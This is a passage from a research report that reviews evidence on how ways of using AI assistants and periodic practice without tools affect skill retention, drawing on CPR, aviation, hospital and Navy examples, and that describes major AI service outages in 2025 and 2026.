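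Finally, the calculation leaves out the value of doing things oneself, though some participants in Oh's study liked parts of doing so. Someone may keep finding her own way around a city, or writing her own letters, because she likes being a person who can. That justifies the time even if her AI assistant never fails, though an employer might reasonably decline to pay for it.

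## Which ways of using an AI assistant preserve skill?

Practising without a tool takes time, which cost the office in the last example $7,200 a year. Staff might need less practice if their ordinary work with an assistant kept them thinking. In the trials discussed so far, people who chose to ask for hints or explanations did better alone afterwards than people who asked for answers, but they may have been more skilled to begin with. Other researchers have instead assigned people a way of working with the assistant.

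Studies suggest that people who get hints, or who have to do part of the work themselves, usually do better on an unassisted test than people who use the same assistant freely. Few assistant designs have led to better test results than working alone, and many of the tests came straight after practice.

### Hints in place of answers

An assistant that gives only hints restricts its user the most, because she can't get the answer from it. Teachers call this kind of help scaffolding. It supports a learner's own attempt, and the teacher reduces it as the learner improves.

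Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards a particular way of using an AI tool and compared them with learners who used the tool without being steered.

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish schools) | +0.18 |
| Structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
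| Requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| Written guidance, in another trial | No gain |
| Scaffolded tutor | No clear difference |

Because these figures compare two ways of using AI, a gain doesn't mean anyone learned more than they would have without AI. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey, for instance, only prevented harm. The 0.78 result is so far from the others that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

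*Beyond Access* (2026) describes a study in an undergraduate statistics course where some students had a guided AI assistant, some had an unrestricted one and some had none. All of them took quizzes and a final exam without help. On the quiz with the clearest gap, the guided group averaged 23 points more than the group without AI (confidence interval 5 to 39) and 16 more than the unrestricted group (0 to 33). On the final exam it was 14 points ahead of both, but those intervals included zero, so chance could explain the lead. During practice, the guided group had no consistent advantage.

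Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of an AI tutor, in a physics course at Harvard. According to Riva and colleagues, it was a crossover trial with 194 undergraduates, so each student learned both with the tutor and in class. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together before the lecturer explains them. KQED reports that students did the same activities with the tutor, which Kestin had given the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that they also felt more engaged and motivated.

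Active learning is a demanding comparison, so the study is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI tutor can teach. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the tutor mattered, because students also worked with it one to one and no group used an ordinary chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics teacher notes that the study covered only two weeks of one introductory course. A chatbot that someone opens at home also doesn't have a lecturer's notes to work from.

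Designers also have to make the tutor stick to hints when a student argues with it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes that a separate program decide how much help to allow, based on the student's record. That program never reads what she types, so arguing can't get her more help. The tutor offers increasingly strong hints, while another program checks its replies for solution code. Only the instructor can unlock the full solution.

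### An attempt before any help

A less restrictive design gives full help, but only after the user has worked alone for a while. By then she has had to recall what she knows and has found where she is stuck, so she can ask about that part. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who worked longer before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to wait, so the waiting may not have caused the difference.

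*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which people writing an essay could use an assistant only early on, only late, throughout or never. With enough time, late access worked best, and people who had the assistant from the start tended to write worse essays than people who never had it. When time was short, people with access from the start wrote the best essays, and late access helped very little.

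People with late access could check their essays with the assistant, so the result doesn't show what they could do alone. But it suggests why a rule such as "try it yourself first" tends to fail at work. The rule helps when people have time to think, but under a deadline someone who follows it will produce worse work than a colleague who ignores it.

### A judgement before the advice appears

For decisions such as diagnoses, a system can require people to commit to an answer before it shows them the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" make people stop and reason before they act. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

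In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested AI advice with cognitive forcing functions, which are designed to make people think about the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that these reduced overreliance compared with the usual approach of showing an explanation alongside the AI's suggestion. People found the most effective versions the most frustrating or cumbersome. The 2021 study was influential because it showed that explanations alone were not enough to make people think. But it measured how people used advice when they received it, and did not test whether they kept any skill.

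*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, with one in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a human approves the final choice. Even when the advice came with explanations, in a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, independent judgements gave more accurate results except where people did no better than a coin flip.

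A person who sees the advice before forming her own view will find it hard to judge whether the advice is right. If she has already recorded a judgement, she knows to look again if the advice differs from it. In the mammography experiment, recording a judgement first would at least have made readers form an opinion before they saw the software's misleading suggestions.

Doing the whole task before seeing the AI's result should also preserve skill, but the research measured accuracy and didn't test people without the AI afterwards. This approach gives up some of the time that AI might save. A hospital that bought software to speed up the reading of scans may not want its doctors to read every scan in full before they see the result.

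### Why people misjudge what they can do alone

The remaining designs let people ask for anything but try to influence what they ask for. These designs have to work even though people often can't tell how an assistant is affecting their abilities.

Someone working alone finds out what she can't do by getting stuck, and an assistant that gets her past that point keeps her from finding out. The solution also looks obvious as she reads it, so she can mistake following the steps for being able to produce them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites 2005 research by Koriat and Bjork, which found that learners overestimate their understanding when they study with support that the test will not provide.

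Experienced people also misjudge how a tool affects their work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had been about 20% faster.

The Middlebury students made a similar mistake. Those who had worked without AI thought that using it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI predicted a gain of 3.0, which was close. Both groups underestimated their own scores, though, guessing that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly when they had answered 51%.

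It is easy to agree with advice to use AI less and still ignore it. Most of the Middlebury students already knew that AI can help or harm learning. Among those who named any effect of AI on learning, 69% named both a helpful one and a harmful one, and the most common point was that it depends on how people use AI. But a student who feels she understands the solution in front of her has no reason to think her own use is harming her.

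The advice also doesn't distinguish asking for an answer from asking for an explanation, so someone who follows it may give up explanations that would have taught her something. Maier's participants asked for more whole answers when they had less confidence in their own ability, and those people have the most reason to keep using the assistant, whatever anyone tells them.

More specific advice has sometimes worked. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* describes a trial at a university in Chile, where some students received emails promoting a course assistant. The emails increased use of the assistant but had no effect on learning. Before the final exam, other randomly chosen students received three emails encouraging them to use the assistant in ways that help people learn, and they did better in the exam. This appears to be the guidance trial in the table above with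 a gain of 0.22 standard deviations. In the other guidance trial, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in their exams.

### Feedback on how much people lean on the assistant

Unlike general advice, software can show someone what she did ten minutes ago. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone, with new numbers but the same kinds of calculation.

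The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI. The other four had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the whole answer only if they asked for it. After each problem, two of those four groups also received a short message that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding next time. The message did not tell them to ask for less help.

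Two groups earned points for effort, and one of them also had the feedback. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Practice problems on which people asked for the whole answer | Unassisted test |
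|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 78% | 10% | 64% |

Compared with people in the two groups that had the assistant without feedback, people in the two groups that received feedback had 0.47 times the odds of asking for a whole answer (confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and 1.51 times the odds of getting a test question right (0.98 to 2.33).

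The effects look smaller in everyday terms. Over nine practice problems, people with feedback asked for about one whole answer each, and people without it asked for about one and a half. In the test, the groups with feedback scored five or six percentage points higher, or about a third of a question out of six. Both results were statistically significant because the researchers had predicted the direction and used one-sided tests, as Dahmani and Bohbot did in Montreal. With ordinary two-sided tests, both would have narrowly missed significance.

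The groups with feedback did about as well in the test as people who had practised without AI. The group with only the assistant scored slightly lower than the people without AI, but that gap could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.42 to 1.51). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the assistant did harm that feedback could undo. Despite the paper's title, it also can't show whether anyone lost a skill they already had, because nobody took a test before practising.

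Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant did little harm because people had to ask for the whole answer. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group did, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu's second experiment said they mainly wanted answers. If they are right, an assistant that explains first and gives the whole answer only on request might protect people about as well as more elaborate designs. It would be cheap to build, but the experiment couldn't test their explanation because no group had an assistant that volunteered answers.

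The feedback may have interrupted people's habit of asking for whole answers without helping them judge their own ability more accurately. People who received it were no better at predicting their test scores or at telling which of their answers were right. They were as likely as the assistant-only group to ask for a whole answer at least once, but after asking for one, they asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

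### Rewards and prices

The reward had no significant effect on requests for whole answers or on test scores. But people who could earn it had 0.39 times the odds of asking the assistant for any help on a given problem, and they tended to ask for less guidance too. They also reported more mental effort than people who received feedback. A reward for working alone can therefore discourage useful help as well as harmful help.

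In the logic-puzzle experiment, people gave up points worth real money to get help. Those who paid 2.7 cents a request asked for help 3.3 times on average, compared with 6.7 times for those who paid 1.5 cents, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who paid more were also about 25 seconds faster on each of the final puzzles, which they did alone.

Prices may have worked better there because the only help available was part of the answer, so a higher price could not discourage anyone from asking for an explanation. A company that wants its staff to keep their skills should probably not reward them for using AI less overall, because it would be hard to discourage requests for answers without also discouraging requests for explanations.

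### What the restrictions cost

Users can usually get round an AI assistant's restrictions. To study this, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave students in a large programming course a chatbot that explained ideas but did not write the code, with a "See Solution" button that switched the restriction off. Of the 885 students who did the exercises, half pressed the button on at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it on all three.

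Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use the button on every problem, and they left more of their work until the last day. Students said they pressed it because they needed help, were short of time, lacked self-control or were curious. Their teachers had told them they were welcome to use it, so students elsewhere might use it less.

Students who used the solution button on all three problems averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Students who used it once or twice did as well as those who never did. The solutions didn't necessarily do harm, since weaker students needed them more, but the results do mean that optional restrictions tend to protect the students who need them least.

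Students can get around compulsory restrictions. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework*, a physics teacher describes building a question-asking tutor for a class of about 15. He found it excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could open an unrestricted chatbot in another tab. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system.

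Designers therefore have to limit how often a tutor refuses. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* treats excessive blocking as a problem that should be measured and fixed, because students who give up on the tutor go back to an unrestricted chatbot. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) proposes that tutors look for signs of copying, such as a sudden jump in solution quality or a large block of pasted text, and then ask the learner to explain her reasoning. This resembles Maier's feedback, but it remains a proposal, and the paper concedes that software can't reliably distinguish careful copying from real competence.

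### Tests after a delay

Maier and colleagues, the logic-puzzle researchers and Bastani's team in Turkey all tested people straight after practice. Kestin's trial lasted only two weeks, so none of these results can show that a way of using AI preserves skill for months. The final exams in Chile and in the statistics course are somewhat more relevant because they measured what students could do at the end of a course.

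The Middlebury students took their unassisted test a week later, but they had chosen how to use the chatbot. About a quarter of those who used it had it both explain things and do some of the writing. These students scored 0.28 standard deviations above the control group, slightly higher than students who worked with the chatbot but had it do none of the writing. The group was too small to rule out chance, but the result suggests that letting an assistant draft some of the text may do little harm if the person also uses it to understand the subject.

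### Learning modes from AI companies

The big AI companies now offer study versions of their chatbots, including ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. These versions ask guiding questions and encourage users to reason for themselves. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT accepts that the standard version can be used as an "answer machine".

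Study mode began as written instructions to the ordinary model. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* says this made it quick to adjust but could make its behaviour inconsistent. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. An instruction-based mode can't do much for someone who doesn't want it, since they can open an ordinary chat.

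OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's own randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. A control group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries turned off. The other students used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students using study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would mean 69 instead of 60. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and technical problems had cut into their study time.

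The study had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether study mode made the difference. At Middlebury, students with an ordinary chatbot also learned more than students with search engines, so study mode's advantage may come from having any AI that explains things. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, and it published only a summary, before finishing its analysis.

Google has tested its tutoring model, LearnLM, in British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial on a maths platform that compared human tutoring and pre-written hints with LearnLM chats supervised by expert human tutors. The trial is useful for schools that can pay for supervision, but a student using a learning mode at home has nobody checking the replies.

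OpenAI says the important question is whether the gains last. With the University of Tartu and Stanford, it is studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. It had not yet published long-term results when it announced the study in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026).

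## What practice without the tool keeps a skill ready?

An assistant that gives hints can keep people thinking, but they are still working with help. People who may have to work alone during an outage also need to practice working alone, and most workplaces can spare only a little time for that.

The best evidence on how to use that time comes from resuscitation training, where a few minutes of practice every month works much better than a session once a year. Airlines, hospitals and the US Navy also make people practise skills they seldom use, but there is much less evidence of how well their methods work.

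### Spacing, overlearning and self-testing

People usually remember more if they spread their practice over several days than if they do the same amount in one sitting. In 2006, Rohrer and Taylor taught college students to solve one kind of maths problem. Some did ten practice problems in one sitting, and others split the same ten between two sittings a week apart. Both groups did about equally well in a test a week later. After four weeks, the students who had split their practice scored 64%, against 32% for the others.

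Rohrer and Taylor also tested overlearning, or extra practice after the first success. Students who worked nine problems in one sitting did no better one or four weeks later than students who worked three. This seems to conflict with Driskell's meta-analysis, in which the typical person who overlearned remembered more than did about 74% of the people who stopped sooner.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Driskell found that the benefit shrinks over the weeks after practice, and Rohrer and Taylor waited at least a week before they tested anyone. Someone with limited time, such as an office worker learning to check contracts, would therefore probably do better to stop after a few examples and do more the following week. Chest compressions may be worth drilling for longer, because a rescuer needs to do them without thinking, but the extra drilling doesn't replace later refreshers.

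People also remember more if they test themselves. In another 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. Five minutes later, the students who reread it remembered 81% of the ideas and those who tested themselves remembered 75%. A week later, the rereading group remembered 42% and the self-testing group 56%.

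Self-testing suits skills people need when a tool fails, because it makes them work without the tool. A nurse who tries to write out a drug calculation before opening the app practises the skill and finds out whether she still has it. These experiments used short texts and single types of problem, though, and lasted only a few weeks.

### Resuscitation refreshers

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) uses chest compressions and rescue breaths to keep blood and oxygen moving when someone's heart has stopped. Health workers must do it well as soon as it is needed, but many seldom do it. They usually learn it in a single course and retrain every one or two years. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a guideline on resuscitation teaching, reports that their skills often decline within three months.

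Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned 167 nurses to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, a nurse did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with a coach and a display showing her performance. She repeated this until her CPR was excellent, up to three times. Excellent meant that at least 90% of the compressions were the right depth and speed, with the chest rising fully after each one.

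After a year, 58% of the nurses who practised monthly could do excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Each monthly session involved at most six minutes of CPR, or 72 minutes over the year, not counting the time it took to get to the manikin.

The monthly group practised more in total as well as more often, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from spacing. This doesn't matter much to a hospital that wants its nurses ready on any given day. A bigger concern is that 42% of the nurses who practised every month still fell short, although the standard was strict.

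Other trials have mostly had similar results. The American Heart Association reviewed seven in which people had refreshers every one to six months or none at all, and it now recommends refreshers after any course taught in one block. Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* and also found that people generally kept the skill better with spaced training, but warned that several of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

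Nearly all of this research measures performance on a manikin, but one study found that fewer babies died after a hospital programme introduced weekly sessions of three to five minutes on resuscitating newborns. The study was not randomised, so other changes in care may have contributed.

More frequent sessions also lose more people. In one of the trials the American Heart Association reviewed, attendance fell as refreshers became more frequent. A review of children's resuscitation, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found that as little as two minutes of training a month might help, but that frequent retraining can have high dropout rates. Monthly practice that half the staff attend may work less well than practice every three months that everyone attends.

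People may also improve only at the exercise they repeat. Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training*, randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to train for 10 to 15 minutes a month or one full day a year. After 12 months, the monthly group scored 4.7 out of 5 and started CPR after 13 seconds, while the annual group scored 4.2 and took 18 seconds. But the test used the scenario that the monthly group had rehearsed all year, so part of their advantage may have come from knowing what would happen next.

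Feedback is probably part of why these sessions work. People find it hard to judge the depth of their own chest compressions, and even instructors often misjudge it by eye. In 17 randomised trials with health workers, devices that measured compressions during training had a moderate to large effect on compression quality. People who occasionally work without a tool but never learn whether they got the answer right may benefit much less.

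### Calculating when to refresh

Someone who manages a less well studied skill has to choose an interval without a trial to go by. Suppose staff score 100 on an unassisted test at the end of training and 70 six months later, and the minimum acceptable score is 80. The simplest assumption after a straight line is exponential decay, in which people lose the same proportion of their remaining score each month. If *k* is the rate of loss and *t* the number of months, then

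score = 100 × e^(−*kt*)

The score of 70 at six months gives *k* = ln(100/70) ÷ 6, or about 0.059, a loss of nearly 6% a month. The score reaches 80 when *t* = ln(100/80) ÷ 0.059, or about 3.8 months, so the refresher should come before then.

Forgetting often follows a power law instead. People lose a lot at first and then less and less, so they may drop below the minimum much sooner. The four curves in the table all start at 100 and reach 70 after six months. The two power-law rows use score = 100 × (1 + *t*)^(−*b*), with *t* in months in one and in days in the other.

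| Assumed curve | Score after one month | Time until the score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 95 | 4 months |
| Exponential | 94 | 3.8 months |
| Power law, time in months | 88 | 2.4 months |
| Power law, time in days | 79 | 25 days |

Two test scores can't show which curve is right, so the manager should measure the interval. The curves differ by up to 16 points after one month, so a test then would rule some of them out. She should test different people at one, three and six months, because taking a test is also practice.

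The calculation also uses an average, but some people forget faster. Someone who drops to 60 in six months would reach the minimum of 80 after about 2.6 months on the exponential curve. If everyone refreshes at 3.8 months, that person will have been below the minimum for more than a month.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, tried to solve this with personal schedules. They randomly assigned nursing students to refresh their CPR every three months, every six months, or on dates chosen by software. The software fitted learning and forgetting curves, including a power law, to each student's scores. It predicted when the student's compression score would fall to 75 out of 100, the passing score, and booked a session for that day. Sessions had to be between one week and six months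 apart.

Students on personal schedules averaged 3.28 sessions in the year, compared with four for the three-month group and two for the six-month group. About half needed only two, while 14% needed more than four. After a year, the personal-schedule group's compressions were on average as good as the three-month group's and better than the six-month group's (*d* = 0.34). Their scores varied less than those of either other group, so fewer students were far below the standard.

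The software probably saves time for people who forget slowly and identifies those who forget quickly. But only 225 of the 475 students finished the study, mostly because the others had graduated. The company that makes the manikins funded the study. The software also didn't account for rescue breaths, which the students found harder to learn.

The students' first four sessions had been either days apart or one to three months apart. Those who trained days apart scored higher at the end of these sessions, but their compression scores dropped within three to six months, while the others' held steady. By the end of the year there was no difference between the groups. Oermann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with sessions a few days apart, which gets people to a usable standard sooner, and then lengthening the gaps.

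### Hand-flying rules for pilots

American airline pilots must by law practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator at least every two years, according to the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. These include slow flight, recovery from a full stall, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 faced. Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every three years. According to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, they need recurrent flight training every 12 months, and captains need it every six, though a proficiency check can often replace it.

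To keep flying passengers, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* section allows pilots to do these in a simulator and doesn't require them to fly by hand. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

US and EU regulators recommend hand-flying on ordinary flights but do not require it. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, if the captain judges that the weather, traffic and crew's workload allow it. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them, which suggests the evidence for any particular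 number is thin. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, also encourages airlines to offer this practice.

Airlines don't always follow this advice. In the survey that Halldale describes, pilots commented that many airlines discourage or even prohibit hand-flying on real flights. One pilot said that less experienced pilots practise it less than their senior colleagues, although they have more to learn.

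The FAA also doubts that routine checks measure the skill well. Pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises in advance, such as an approach with one engine out, and can become good at them without being good at anything else. The FAA suggests adding surprises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, the automatic throttle or help from air traffic control. This would also exercise the mental skills that Casner's pilots had lost. The ambulance trial had the same weakness as these checks, because its monthly group knew the test.

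In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) found that, among 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, those with more practice tended to fly better by hand. This supports having a policy on hand-flying practice, but it doesn't show that a particular policy works. An airline could test a new policy by scoring pilots on an unexpected exercise before the change and again a year later.

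### Hospital downtime drills

Hospitals prepare for the loss of their computer systems, including the electronic records of patients' prescriptions and test results. Medicare requires participating American hospitals to test their emergency plans twice a year, but a hospital can choose a flood or a mass accident as the scenario instead of a computer failure. German hospitals must by law prepare for attacks on their IT.

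*Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes how one German university hospital prepared to work without its computers. Over eight months, staff examined every process that depended on computers, created paper alternatives where necessary and wrote an emergency plan for each area. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computing centre then rehearsed a 72-hour failure, while the hospital's crisis managers directed the response.

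Afterwards, 85% of the participants rated the exercise as worthwhile, but that rating does not measure whether they could prescribe safely on paper. Preparing for the exercise may have been as useful as the exercise itself, because it addresses the problem the care home's staff faced when nobody could rebuild the old way of working.

Practice is easier to measure when staff work through cases. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a 2026 study in which staff at a South Korean hospital dealt with a complete failure of the records system on a virtual copy of the hospital. Seven simulated patients went through registration, consultation, tests, prescription and payment. A hospital can count the errors and delays in an exercise like this and compare them with those at the next drill.

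Hospitals can also use planned maintenance to measure how they cope without their usual systems. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions, including orders for tests, through an emergency program, and took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average to complete each one. But the hospital had warned everyone, the shutdown began at 2 a.m., and staff still had a working backup program. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do with paper on a busy Monday.

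### The US Navy and the stars

A ship's officer can find her position without satellites through celestial navigation, using a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon, then the exact time and printed tables to calculate her location. The US Naval Academy cut its full course in this skill in the late 1990s. The Navy ended all training in it across the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

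The Navy reversed this because a cyberattack could disable its electronic navigation. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that training returned for ships' navigators in 2011 and that the academy resumed brief lessons in 2015. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* adds that the lessons are compulsory for third-year students. The Navy also put celestial navigation back into its manual of core skills for new officers, to make sure the teaching continues. The Surface Warfare School, where the Navy trains officers for its ships, went further, with 26 hours of classes and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

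These requirements cover learning the skill. It is unclear how often officers have to refresh it, or whether anyone has tested how accurately they can fix a position years later. An officer who takes a few lessons at 20 and never uses a sextant again will probably have lost most of the skill by 30. She may still relearn it faster than a beginner, which would help during a long war but not on the first night without satellites.

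The Navy's decision does prevent never-skilling across the whole service. If the Navy had waited another 20 years, most of the officers who had used a sextant at sea would have retired, leaving few people to teach the others.

### Practising on wrong answers

The drills for pilots, nurses and sailors mostly prepare people for a tool that has visibly stopped, and do little to prepare them for one that is still running but giving bad advice. Someone who writes a care plan by hand each month should get better at writing care plans, but she may still approve a faulty one from the software because she hasn't practised doubting its advice.

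Errors are hard to catch partly because they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As AI assistants make fewer mistakes, people checking their work may therefore overlook a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

Planting errors is one way to keep people alert. Some airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags, then telling the screener that the image was a test. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. More thorough checking reduced the risk of following bad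 advice but did not remove it.

Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, propose similar exercises for AI assistants. Learners would judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation, then explain any change of mind. The advice would be good in some cases and wrong but plausible in others, to teach learners when to look further. They did not test these exercises.

The organiser of such an exercise should count false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose ten of 100 AI drafts contain planted mistakes. One reviewer flags eight of the ten and wrongly rejects five of the 90 sound drafts. Another flags all ten but also rejects 60 sound ones. The second reviewer caught more errors, but she rejected 70 of the 100 drafts, so the assistant would save her office very little time. The organiser also needs a list of the planted mistakes to make sure none reaches a customer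 or a patient.

### AI-free practice at work

Some employers may want to set aside an afternoon a month when staff work without AI. None of the workplace trials described so far tested whether regular practice like this helps. The trials with developers and patent lawyers took AI away only to measure people's skills. Liu and colleagues also suggest occasional unaided tasks for less experienced workers, mainly to show whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

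The colonoscopy studies come closest to a natural test of whether practice without AI preserves skill, because the Polish and Japanese doctors all regularly worked without the software. The Polish doctors' detection rate still fell, so working without AI some of the time may not be enough by itself. Doctors aren't told which growths they missed during an ordinary colonoscopy, whereas the nurses in the CPR trials saw at once whether they had pressed hard enough.

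Employers who try AI-free practice should use tasks with a known right answer, such as last year's cases, and show people their mistakes straight afterwards. Staff could do each case alone, then compare their work with the correct answer and the AI's answer. This would take little longer than ordinary unaided practice and would also show them where the AI goes wrong.

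## How should public services and households prepare for AI outages?

Employers can schedule practice without AI for a quiet afternoon, but an outage comes without notice and may affect a hospital, its suppliers and its patients' families at the same time.

The large AI outages of 2025 and 2026 lasted from about half an hour to more than a day. A second AI supplier would have helped in some of them, but suppliers can fail at the same time. Much of governments' planning for cyberattacks and power cuts would also help in an AI outage, but it seldom covers whether anyone could still do the work that AI now does. Aviation has prepared most thoroughly for losing a digital aid, because satellite navigation gets jammed. Even there, regulators have kept the old radio beacons working without showing that pilots can still navigate by them.

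### Three outages

On 18 November 2025 many people could not open ChatGPT because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that a change to a database's permissions made it write extra entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people, which doubled the file's size (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage*, Cloudflare's newer software could not load a file that large and returned errors instead. Cloudflare refreshes the file often, so the bad version spread quickly around the world. The failure lasted about six hours and also affected Claude and Perplexity, which other companies run.

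ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble on the morning of 3 September 2026. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). The table combines times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), both of which rely on the companies' status pages.

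| Service | Errors began (UTC) | How long they lasted | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | about 3 hours | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | up to about 3½ hours | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | 34 minutes, then a second spell later | A routing error |

Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other, possibly because both depended on the same data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic rents the site from SpaceX. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage, but Anthropic did not name an outside supplier, and nobody has confirmed that the two failures had the same cause. OpenAI's error began 80 minutes later and may be a coincidence. The big cloud companies had reported no major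 incident at the time, though CircleID points out that the services may share a dependency that public status pages don't show.

The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 disrupted the Copilot assistant along with email, Teams calls and shared files, and people in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. The connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's Microsoft files also had problems. People could still chat with either assistant, but it might not have been able to find the email they wanted to discuss.

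In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that its email service uses. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft's systems would normally have coped with all three, but the defect caused the servers to stop responding under the load. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, it was still clearing a backlog of emails and had not declared the problem solved.

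The failures at three companies have published explanations. Cloudflare had changed a database setting, OpenAI had made a routing error, and Microsoft had been doing maintenance. None of the companies blamed an attacker, and defences against hackers would not have prevented these outages. However, a service that can run without its computers is better prepared for both attacks and accidental failures.

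### Why a second supplier may fail too

Having an account with a second AI company can help during an outage, but the second service may fail too. On 3 September, a Claude user who switched to ChatGPT could have worked for another 80 minutes before it also began to fail, while switching to Grok would have gained her almost nothing.

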